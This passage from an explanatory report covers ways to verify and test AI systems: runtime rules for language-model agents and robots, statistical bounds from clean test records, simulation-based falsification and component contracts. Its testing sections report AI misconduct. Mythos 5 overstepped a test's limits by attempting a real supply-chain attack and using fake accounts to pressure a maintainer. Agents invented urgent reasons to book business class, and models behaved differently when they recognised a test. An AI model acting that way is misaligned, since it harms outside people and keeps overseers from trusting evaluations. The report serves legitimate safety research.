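There is usually enough time to check a single action, since an email can wait a few milliseconds for a check or an hour for the user's approval. Harm that builds up over several steps is harder to catch. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, an agent reads a supplier's document, then a confidential file, and then emails somebody outside the company. Each step can be legitimate, but together they may mean that instructions hidden in the document have caused a leak. Among 1,931 successful attacks in AgentDojo, Kekatos and colleagues found that a rule fired before the final harmful action in 52.4% of cases, only at that action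 in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. Blocking the final action is enough if that action does the damage, but not if five earlier emails each gave away part of a secret.

### Rules for language-model agents

The simplest rules mainly check the action the agent is about to take. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before any money transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. The researchers tested 25 rules on an agent asked to write risky programs. The agent tried to run code in 422 of 750 tasks, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Most of the other 89 did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

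Many company rules concern the order of actions. For instance, a shop's agent must confirm who a customer is before it opens an order. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translate such rules into logic. Whenever the language model proposes an action, a solver checks whether the record of past actions can still satisfy every rule once the new action is added. If it cannot, the model has to propose a different action. The researchers proved that if the record complies with the rules, it will still comply after any action the system issues.

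They tested this on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, and the agents followed the rules in every run. That result follows from the theorem, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed. It cannot show that the rules capture everything the company wants. The guarantee also assumes that no other program changes the shop's data during the check. The comparison with unguarded agents is more informative. In 17 retail cases, a simulated customer pressed for something forbidden, such as a refund to the wrong account. Without the rules, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time.

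Information-flow rules restrict where data may go. Palumbo and colleagues write theirs in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases. Their monitor keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others. An event is "tainted" if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and labels for secret data spread the same way. One rule blocks any email to an outsider that is both tainted and secret, which covers the example of the supplier's document.

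The graph is an over-approximation because nobody can tell which sentences in its input influenced a language model's output, so the monitor assumes that all of them did. This makes the rule safe but strict. Once the agent has read one untrusted page, everything it writes counts as tainted. Palumbo and colleagues compared a strict information-flow policy from an earlier system, FIDES, with their own policy, which checks separately for each action whether the user requested it and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. Under their policy, an agent can still act after reading untrusted text.

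Programs can also analyse a set of access rules before anyone uses it, for example to find contradictions or list the conditions that would allow a sensitive action. Cedar, an access-policy language from Amazon, has a formally verified procedure for evaluating its rules. Palumbo and colleagues note that decisions in systems like Cedar depend on who is asking and what they want to use, and little on what happened earlier. Their monitor also takes earlier events into account. They tested it on a group of agents that need a supervisor's approval to look up drug-safety data. Without the monitor, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

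Blocking an action without suggesting another can leave an agent stuck. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents repeatedly tried the same blocked action. The paper's shield uses the game described above to find actions that are safe and bring the task closer to completion. If an agent tries to book a flight before checking the distance, which the company's travel manual requires it to do first, the shield blocks the booking and suggests the distance check. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished while a required booking is outstanding.

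| Study | Rules | Tasks and model | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Order of actions | 50 airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | From 30% to 0% | From 42.0% to 43.5% | 44%, measured on Qwen3-32B |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Information flow | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | From 14.1% to 0.6% | From 83.7% to 33.2% | 72% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Request and source of each action | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | From 14.1% to 0.9% | From 83.7% to 62.5% | 30% |
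| Palumbo and colleagues | Airline's policy | 50 airline tasks, three models | Not given | From 74.7% to 81.5% | 5% |
| Anand and colleagues | Airline's policy, with suggestions | 44 airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini | Not given | From 34% to 61% (five successes in five attempts) | Negligible |

With the rules in place, agents completed fewer legitimate tasks in AgentDojo but more of the airline tasks. An airline task counts as a success only if the agent follows the airline's policy, so an agent that wrongly cancels a ticket fails the task, and blocking the cancellation gives it another chance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports the same effect for small Python checks, because they prevent wrong database changes that the agent could not repair later. In AgentDojo, many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on text from outside sources, and a rule that treats such text as untrusted blocks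 those tasks along with the attacks.

Much of the delay arises when a blocked agent has to call the language model again to find another way. Checking itself adds less. In the airline tasks, the monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues typically reached a decision in less than a millisecond.

### Robots that follow a language model's plans

A language model can take seconds to answer, while a robot's control loop may run hundreds of times a second. *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey by Du and Chan (2026), therefore recommends using the model as a slow supervisor that chooses goals and limits, while a fast controller with proven properties moves the machine. Safety filters, such as control barrier functions, check the model's output before it reaches the hardware.

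Du and Chan treat a wrong output from the model as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. Suppose the model sets a target speed that is wrong by at most 0.3 m/s, and the controller's command changes by at most twice the error in the target. The command is then wrong by at most 0.6 units, and standard methods can show whether the controller can tolerate an error of that size. Du and Chan present this as a template, not a theorem, and they call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. The template works better for numbers than for plans, because an error such as a household robot picking up the wrong bottle has no natural size.

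Plans therefore need rules of their own. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on a household robot whose instructions included "Fill a mug with water, then pour it onto a laptop." The language model turns this into a list of steps, and the software checks each step before the robot carries it out. One rule stops the robot from pouring unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet. In temporal logic, it is

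□(pour → may_get_wet(target)).

Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, but with them it carried out none in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took about a millisecond, and runs lasted ten seconds on average. Twelve rules covered the 250 hazardous tasks, and the pouring rule alone stopped 96.

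These results are for hazards the researchers knew about when they wrote the rules. They also had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write rules after seeing a tenth of the examples. Those rules detected 71% of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. Another was meant to keep unsuitable objects off the stove, but it didn't flag a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat.

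The same kind of filter works for driving. SanDRA, for example, checks a language model's driving choices against formal traffic rules. Wang and colleagues also applied their rules to a conventional self-driving system in eight situations where it had broken traffic rules or got stuck. The system complied in every run when using hand-written rules, and in five of the eight situations when using rules written by o1.

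### Rules about actions and rules about meaning

Rules about which action the system takes transfer well from robots to language-model agents. Ordinary software can check the name of a command, the address on an email, the size of a payment, or whether an approval came first. The proof does not depend on the model's size or how it reached its decision.

Rules about a text's meaning or effects do not transfer in the same way. A monitor can enforce an hourly limit on emails by counting them, but to enforce "never send a misleading email" it has to assess whether each email is misleading. The only automatic tools that can make such assessments for arbitrary text are themselves learned models.

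Kekatos and colleagues measured this limit on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Their rules about actions flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved leaked private information, false statements or dangerous advice, which can occur without any unusual action. Palumbo and colleagues found the same limit in AgentDojo. After they excluded attacks whose harmful actions the monitor had blocked, the few remaining attacks all concerned the agent's final written answer, which the monitor did not check.

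Developers can combine a formal rule with a learned judge, as Anand and colleagues do. In their travel example, the manual allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. A second language model reads the request and fills in a form that includes "urgent: yes" or "urgent: no". The shield then applies the rule to the form. This prevents agents from inventing an urgent reason so that they can book business class, which the researchers often saw unguarded agents do.

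The shield therefore guarantees that the agent never books business class unless the second model has labelled the request urgent. If that model wrongly labels "I'd hate to miss the opening dinner" as urgent, the shield correctly applies the rule to a false fact. The proofs about rational agents have the same gap. Anand and colleagues found that even small commercial models label requests well enough for their tests, but this is a test result, not a proof. They also note that their shield cannot check the agent's written replies.

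This division only partly matches the one between physical machines and software. Checking a rule about a robot's speed requires only a sensor, but checking the rule about the kettle requires a system that can recognise wine and predict what happens when it boils. An email agent's payment limit is closer to the speed rule, even though the agent is software.

General-purpose agents are also harder to check, because somebody has to write the rules before the agent starts. The agents in the customer-service tests do one kind of job and have a written policy, but no such policy exists for a request like "sort out my travel for next week". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that enforcement guarantees depend on a policy in a formal language, typically over a well-defined set of actions, and that nobody has fully solved how to derive such a policy from plain-language instructions.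 Palumbo and colleagues describe Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. A monitor can enforce that policy exactly, but it will let the agent book a flight on the wrong day if the policy allows it.

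## Testing and what it can establish

A proof or a runtime monitor covers only properties that somebody has written as a formula. Engineers have to test for anything else, such as whether the email agent's replies mislead people. They can calculate how much a long run of tests without a failure proves, and it is less than it seems.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the warehouse robot fails on a fraction p of its deliveries, and the deliveries don't affect one another. The chance that it completes n deliveries without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is 5% when pn is about 3. Engineers who see no failures in n trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 deliveries without a failure, the bound is one failure in 1,000. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise it to about one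 in 630.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would have to keep driving until nearly 100 people had died.

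The same formula applies to a language model. To show that a model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one prompt in a million, developers need to test about 3 million prompts without getting a dangerous answer. If they test only 100,000, a model that fails at exactly that rate has a 90% chance of giving no dangerous answers. If users then send it 100 million prompts a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers a day.

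Running a prompt costs far less than driving a test mile, but a person or program has to judge all 3 million answers. If a program judges them and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people have 3,000 false alarms to read. If the program cannot detect some kind of dangerous answer, the test gives no bound on how often that kind occurs.

The bound also assumes that the trials are drawn independently from the conditions of use. Deliveries in one dry week are poor evidence about wet floors, and 1,000 rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten trials than to 1,000. A narrow machine's operational design domain helps because it specifies the conditions that the trials should represent.

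### Looking for failures on purpose

Most miles are uneventful, so random driving finds rare failures slowly. Engineers can instead simulate the kinds of situations that cause failures. Scenic, a programming language for this purpose, lets them describe a scene by fixing the details that matter and giving ranges for the rest.

In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) used Scenic to recreate a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona. A driver turning left hit a self-driving car going straight through the intersection, and two lanes of stopped traffic hid the cars from each other. Their program puts one car in the turning lane, another where it blocks the view, and a third 5 to 8 metres behind that one. The exact positions vary randomly between runs, so a short program can produce any number of variations on the crash. The researchers could then measure how early a warning from the intersection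 would have to arrive for the self-driving car to brake in time.

Falsification searches for a run that violates the specification. The software scores each run by how close it came to a violation, using measures like those of signal temporal logic, and uses the scores to guide the search. If one run exceeds the required distance by 3 metres and another, with a different car in the background, exceeds it by only 0.2 metres, the software tries more variations on the second run.

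Dreossi and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was meant to begin changing lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. The researchers' search varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. They found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Because the requirement applied to the whole system, it did not need a definition of a cone. Engineers can add the images that caused such failures to the network's training data.

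The 3/n bound does not apply to a guided search, because the search concentrates on bad cases. The share of its trials that fail is not the failure rate in use, and a search that finds no failures may have missed them. Even random trials give a rate only for the ranges the tester chose. In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues varied a cart's starting position and the mass and length of the pole it had to balance. The learned controller failed in 38 of 1,000 random settings. The failure rate in use would be 3.8% only if real carts and poles varied in the same way.

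Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate from tests in which dangerous events are deliberately made more common. Suppose a worker steps out in front of the warehouse robot in one encounter in 10,000, and the robot fails to stop in one in 100 of those cases. The failure rate is then one in a million encounters, so engineers would need 50 million random simulations to see about 50 failures. If they make the worker step out in half of the simulations, they need only 10,000. Workers then step out 5,000 times as often in the simulations as in the warehouse, so each failure is counted as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimate is again one in a million. But the estimate depends on the figure of one in 10,000. If workers really step out ten times as often, the robot will fail ten times as often as the engineers calculated.

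### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

Whether simulation can reveal a fault seems to depend on where the fault lies. *Can Robot Navigation Bugs Be Found in Simulation?* (Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck et al., 2017) examined 33 bugs in the navigation software of outdoor robots and found that a low-fidelity simulator was enough to reproduce 32 of them. This is plausible for navigation because the same program runs in the simulator and on the robot, and it needs only rough shapes and distances. However, the researchers already knew about the bugs, so the result does not establish that a tester would have found all 32 without that knowledge.

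Faults in perception are harder to simulate. *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) describes tests of a car running the self-driving program Apollo 3.5 as it turned right while a pedestrian crossed the road. The team ran 1,294 simulations from a Scenic description, and 2% violated the safety requirement. It then chose seven cases, ranging from robustly safe to a collision, and repeated them on a test track with a real car and a robotic platform in place of the pedestrian.

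Of the track runs that simulation had predicted to be unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe, and they included a collision. Of those predicted to be safe, 93.5% were safe, and none ended in a collision. The car failed because Apollo lost track of the pedestrian several times.

These percentages are rough because they come from seven hand-picked cases of a single manoeuvre, but they suggest that simulation is a good way to choose track tests. If 2% of random track runs were unsafe, the team would have needed about 50 runs to see one failure, whereas more than half of the runs that simulation predicted would fail did so. Simulation is much weaker as proof of safety. Some of the cases were deliberately borderline, but a 6.5% error rate among the "safe" predictions is still far too high to support a claim of one failure in a million.

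### The crash record of a driverless fleet

Road evidence has now reached the scale that Kalra and Paddock described. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It takes the human crash rates from police reports and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

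| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A fleet with a true average of more than nine would rarely have as few as three, so if the human benchmark is right, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

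The record is not yet enough to answer the question about deaths. Waymo groups them with serious injuries. Even if none of the three crashes was fatal, the 3/n bound on fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. That rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis. Testing for more frequent outcomes takes far fewer miles. If the benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the same bound would fall below it after a fleet had driven 800,000 miles with no such crashes.

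Waymo does this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the US road-safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) applies similar benchmarks to 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving. Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for all injuries. It leaves the human rate for serious injuries as reported, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

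The result applies only to Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. The record also pools several years of driving, although strictly speaking the count should start again with every change to the software.

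### Testing language models by the same methods

Programmers have long used property-based testing, in which software generates many inputs and checks that a property holds for all of them. It is useful for language models because the tester can often check whether two answers agree without knowing the correct one. For example, the email agent should pay the same supplier the same amount regardless of which of two unrelated messages it reads first. A program can generate thousands of message pairs, try each pair in both orders, and report any that lead to different payments.

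Developers can also automate the search for failures by having one model invent situations for another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran such a search after one of its own tests went wrong. In that test, in July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

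In the worst case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the incident when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

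Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then tested whether this was an isolated event. They used software to write 100 scenarios in which a model has a cybersecurity task with a stated target. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the network and the internet, so nothing reached real systems. The property under test was that the model must never deliver malicious code to anyone outside the task, which resembles a safety requirement for a robot.

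| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back | Runs in which it stated that tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed | Under 10% |
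| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The search was very effective at finding failures, but its two rates of zero should be interpreted as cautiously as a clean driving record. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% implies about 300 runs or more. If the researchers ran GPT-5.5 equally often, the 3/n upper bound on its rate is about 1%, and the real bound is higher because the runs share 100 scenarios. GPT-5.5 also refrained from attacking mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

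#### Estimating the rate of rare outputs

Language models have one advantage over robots here, which is that a tester can calculate the chance of a particular output without waiting for it to occur. This is possible because the model computes the probability of every possible next piece of text at each step. Suppose a password has four pieces, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 in turn. The chance that a reply begins with the password is the product of these, or one in 25,000. Without this calculation, a tester would need about 75,000 replies, none containing the password, to show that the chance was no higher than this.

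That calculation covers one prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformers produce a given piece of text across a formally defined set of inputs. Importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to lead to the rare output, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and both did better than random sampling.

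Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), studied larger models and behaviour such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce the behaviour, and tracked how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added prompts. The pattern was regular enough to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether a model that behaves well in a small trial is ready for millions of users. Like the 3/n bound, the forecast assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

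### When use stops resembling the tests

Analysts can gather good statistical evidence about a system even when it relies on learning. Waymo's taxis use neural networks, and analysts can count their crashes per mile just as they could if the software were hand-written. The count helps predict future crashes because next month's journeys will resemble last month's. When the taxis move into harder parts of a city, analysts can adjust the comparison with human drivers because they know how often people crash there.

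The mix of requests that an email agent receives is not fixed. Suppose 1% of the test requests are long tasks with many steps, on which the agent fails once in 1,000 attempts, and it never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. If users come to trust it and half of their requests become long tasks, the rate rises to one in 2,000, although the agent has not changed. Developers can correct for this shift if they tested long tasks separately, but not for a use that nobody had thought of when they wrote the tests. People choose general models partly for such unforeseen uses. A hand-written agent that accepted the same requests would have the same problem.

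Attackers make the past record even less relevant, because they choose their inputs after the tests are over. They can look for the one prompt in a million that makes the system fail and reuse it. Automated tools make the search easier. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists one from February 2026, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that generates "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards.

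People can attack a self-driving car too, for instance by parking an orange vehicle behind traffic cones. But they have to do it on a particular road and risk being seen, while a malicious message can reach a million mailboxes at once. Testers learn more about how well a system resists attackers by measuring how much effort it takes to find a failure than by measuring how often random prompts cause one.

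### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that bias results. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no real victim, so the test overstates the danger. A model may also behave well because it suspects that its own conduct is being tested, in which case the test understates the danger.

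Järviniemi and colleagues measured this second kind of suspicion in the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct in 45% of its answers. Anthropic's newer models recognised the test much more often and attacked much less, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of the test.

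Such recognition can make a large number of trials nearly uninformative. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. A developer who sees 3,000 runs without a failure calculates a failure rate below one in 1,000. But the model mistook only about 30 of those runs for real use, so the valid bound is about one in 10. Ten times as many tests would improve it only to one in 100, and the developer does not know the 99% figure. The runs are no longer independent samples from the conditions of use, because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

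Brakes cannot behave differently because they are being tested. Their stopping distance depends on speed, load and road surface, whether or not an inspector is present. Narrow machines can behave differently under test if somebody programs them to. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected an emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes. Investigators could look for that code. A language model can recognize a test without such code, because it has learned from text that describes how people test AI. An agent can also find clues about its situation. When UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed-off test environment in April 2026, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

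Models also mistake reality for a test. During the July incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Making simulations more convincing may stop models from recognising tests, but it cannot stop them from dismissing real people as simulated.

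Better simulations seem possible. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that the models they tested could not reliably tell the study's simulated runs from records of real use. But those were earlier models, and in the later study GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fake in its reasoning in 89% of runs. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts by two Anthropic models to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

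### What exact copies add

Software has advantages that partly make up for these problems. Developers can test many copies of a model in parallel. If each prompt takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies can answer 3 million prompts in a little over eight hours, whereas Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need 12.5 years for their test. The copies all have the same weights, while each robot's brakes wear differently. If developers also fix the random choices and the order of the arithmetic, they can repeat a run exactly.

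Testers of a language model can return to the moment before a failure and change one thing. Testers on a track can't do this with a car and a pedestrian, because they can't put both back exactly where they were. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes an automated tester that goes back when the model notices a mistake in the simulation, corrects the mistake and continues.

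Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a saved point in the July incident. The model began the attack in 83% of the reruns, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The reruns turned a single recorded event into an estimate of how likely each model was to attack in that situation.

Järviniemi and colleagues reran Mythos 5 to look for causes of its attacks. Before each restart, they edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, the model, when asked, usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed, so a tester who had only asked about its intentions would have reached the wrong conclusion. When they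 also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Copying an AI system makes it easier to run many trials, but does not make the trials more like real use. If every copy detects that it is being tested, running a thousand copies reveals little more than running one. Developers can get closer to real use by replaying requests that users have sent, which works well for single answers. For an agent, the replay departs from the record as soon as the agent takes a different action, and someone must then simulate how the mailbox, websites and people would have responded.

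Records of an agent's test runs are valuable even without a replay, because software can save every step the agent takes. After the four incidents with misconfigured internet access, Anthropic scanned its stored test runs for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million runs that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. It could have missed incidents that the scan or Claude failed to recognise, but it examined what the models had done on the real internet, which no simulation could show.

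## Combining partial guarantees into a claim about the whole system

A customer buying the warehouse robot wants to know whether the whole machine is safe, but most proofs and tests cover only one part. Engineers can combine these partial results using assume-guarantee contracts, which state what each component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold.

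Suppose a robot has a camera network that estimates the distance to the nearest person and a planner that uses this estimate to set the robot's speed.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The aisle is lit and the lens is clean | The estimate is wrong by at most 0.3 m |
| Planner | The estimate is wrong by less than 0.5 m, and nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s | The robot never touches a person while moving |

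Because 0.3 is less than 0.5, the guarantee about perception implies the planner's first assumption. The robot therefore never touches a person while moving, as long as the aisle is lit, the lens is clean and nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s. The engineers who verify the planner don't need to know how the network works. But if the 0.3-metre figure comes from tests, the conclusion about the whole robot also depends on those tests.

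Both teams must also mean the same thing by "distance". Suppose the perception team measures from the camera and the planning team from the front bumper, which is 0.4 metres ahead of the camera. The planner then places a person up to 0.7 metres further away than they are, although each component meets its contract as its own team understands it. Delay has a similar effect. If an estimate is 0.2 seconds old, a worker walking at 1.5 m/s has since moved 0.3 metres, which raises the possible error to 0.6 metres. Zheng and colleagues therefore want interface descriptions to include units, coordinate systems and how long each observation stays valid.

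Contracts can also depend on each other. Suppose images blur at speed, so the network is accurate to 0.3 metres only below 1 m/s, and the planner stays below 1 m/s only if the estimates are accurate. "If A then B, and if B then A" is also true when both are false, so the two contracts alone don't prove that either condition holds. The argument works if it follows the order of events. The robot starts at rest, so the first image is sharp and the first estimate is accurate. The planner therefore chooses a speed below 1 m/s, which keeps the next image sharp, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

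Some guarantees hold only with a certain probability. If perception violates its contract in at most one shift in 100 and the brakes violate theirs in at most one in 200, at least one of the two fails in at most three shifts in 200. Adding the two bounds is valid whether or not the failures are related. Multiplying probabilities is riskier because it assumes the failures are independent, and they may share a cause. Glare from one window could blind two cameras at once, and a shadow could cause errors in successive images.

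### A single model with no interface

Russell and colleagues expected verification to be most feasible for AI systems built from components whose guarantees engineers can combine. The email agent instead uses one network for everything from reading a message to choosing an action. No component passes a statement such as "the sender is a colleague" to another, so there is no interface for which engineers could write a contract.

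The agent's developers could make it print its classification of the sender before it acts. A contract on the printed label would not be enough, because the network might print "outsider" and send the file anyway. The robot's planner has no information about people except the distance estimate. To get the same effect in the agent, the developers would need a separate program that decides whether to send the file using only the printed label.

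Neither learning nor generality causes this problem by itself. A narrow network that turns road images directly into steering commands also has no internal interface, and developers can build a general agent from several components. But generality makes an interface harder to design. The robot's interface carries one number, whereas for a request like "sort out my travel for next week", developers would have to decide in advance everything the reading component might need to pass to the acting one.

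### Keeping the foundation model in an assisting role

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed an architecture that builds such interfaces into robots that use foundation models. In this architecture, the model helps the robot's other software but does not control the robot directly.

The model turns sensor data into a symbolic world model, which lists objects, their properties and the relations between them. For a household robot, an entry might be "glass pitcher, on the table, position accurate to 2 centimetres, valid for half a second". Other software plans the robot's actions from these entries. A monitor checks whether the assumptions in the contracts still hold, and a simple verified controller takes over if they fail, as in a Simplex system. When the model cannot identify an object, it should output "unknown" instead of a guess, so that the planner can keep the robot further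 away from it.

One example is NeuroSymLand, a system for landing drones. Neural networks interpret the ground below, and the system converts their output into statements with probabilities. A reasoning program uses those statements to assess whether a landing site is safe.

Foundation models can also help engineers before the robot goes into use. In TARGET, a model translates traffic rules into a restricted language, and conventional software checks the result and turns it into simulated driving tests. Another system, SAFE, builds tests from accident reports and road sketches. Zheng and colleagues want a separate program to check the model's output wherever correctness has a formal definition.

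The weak point is the step from images to symbols. If the model omits a pedestrian from the list, the planner's reasoning can be formally correct but apply to a street without that pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues expect testing to remain necessary wherever nobody can prove that the symbols match the world. Their research agenda lists verified planners that use foundation models among the open problems.

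### Robots that go directly from images to motion

Vision-language-action models instead turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. An early example, Google DeepMind's RT-2 from 2023, produces those commands much as a language model produces words. Engineers get no list of objects to check, and when the robot fails, they cannot easily tell whether it misread the scene or planned badly.

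The symbolic design loses information instead. In the earlier example, a lamp cord is caught on a pitcher's handle. If the world model has entries for "lamp" and "pitcher" but no relation for "caught on", the planner could prove that the arm hits nothing, and the pitcher would still fall. A network trained on many household scenes might have learned to free the cord first. Nobody could prove that it would, but it would at least have access to the part of the image that shows the caught cord.

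Engineers can still put a filter between an end-to-end model and the motors to limit speed and force. To keep the arm away from people, the filter needs its own distance sensor, because the model doesn't supply a distance estimate. The filter cannot enforce "never serve peanuts to a guest with an allergy", because motor commands do not identify the food. With a symbolic world model, engineers can write that rule using the entries for the food and the guest, but it works only if those entries are correct. The interface is therefore more useful for rules that depend on what objects are than for rules that concern only speed or force.

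### The ordinary software around the model

Every learned system also contains conventional programs. The email agent needs software to run the network, interpret its output, send mail and open files. Engineers can verify these programs with the methods they use for a robot's software, because the programs have source code, fixed rules and often a clear specification.

Errors in the supporting software can change what the network does. Khlaaf and Ryan applied a standard bug-finding tool to the code of YOLO, a program that recognises objects in images, in *Verification of the learned model*. The tool found memory errors that could lead the program to load wrong but plausible weights. It also found that one part of a demonstration program could change an image while another part was still reading it. A proof about the network would not cover either fault. Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that traditional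 code analysis still works for the supporting software, but that the learned model needs new methods.

A verified operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls access to memory and hardware, can protect against faults in both the programs and the network. Researchers proved that one such kernel, seL4, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). If developers run the email agent in a compartment with no access to the payroll file, the kernel blocks every attempt to open the file, whatever the network outputs. The same kernel can isolate a robot's brake controller from its camera software. The guarantee carries over almost completely because the theorem doesn't depend on what the programs are for.

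### Proofs written by AI

Twenty person-years of work is too much for most software projects. The critics who doubted that anyone could build adequate world models also argued that AI would not speed up verification in time to help against the most serious threats. Recent results are a good test of that claim.
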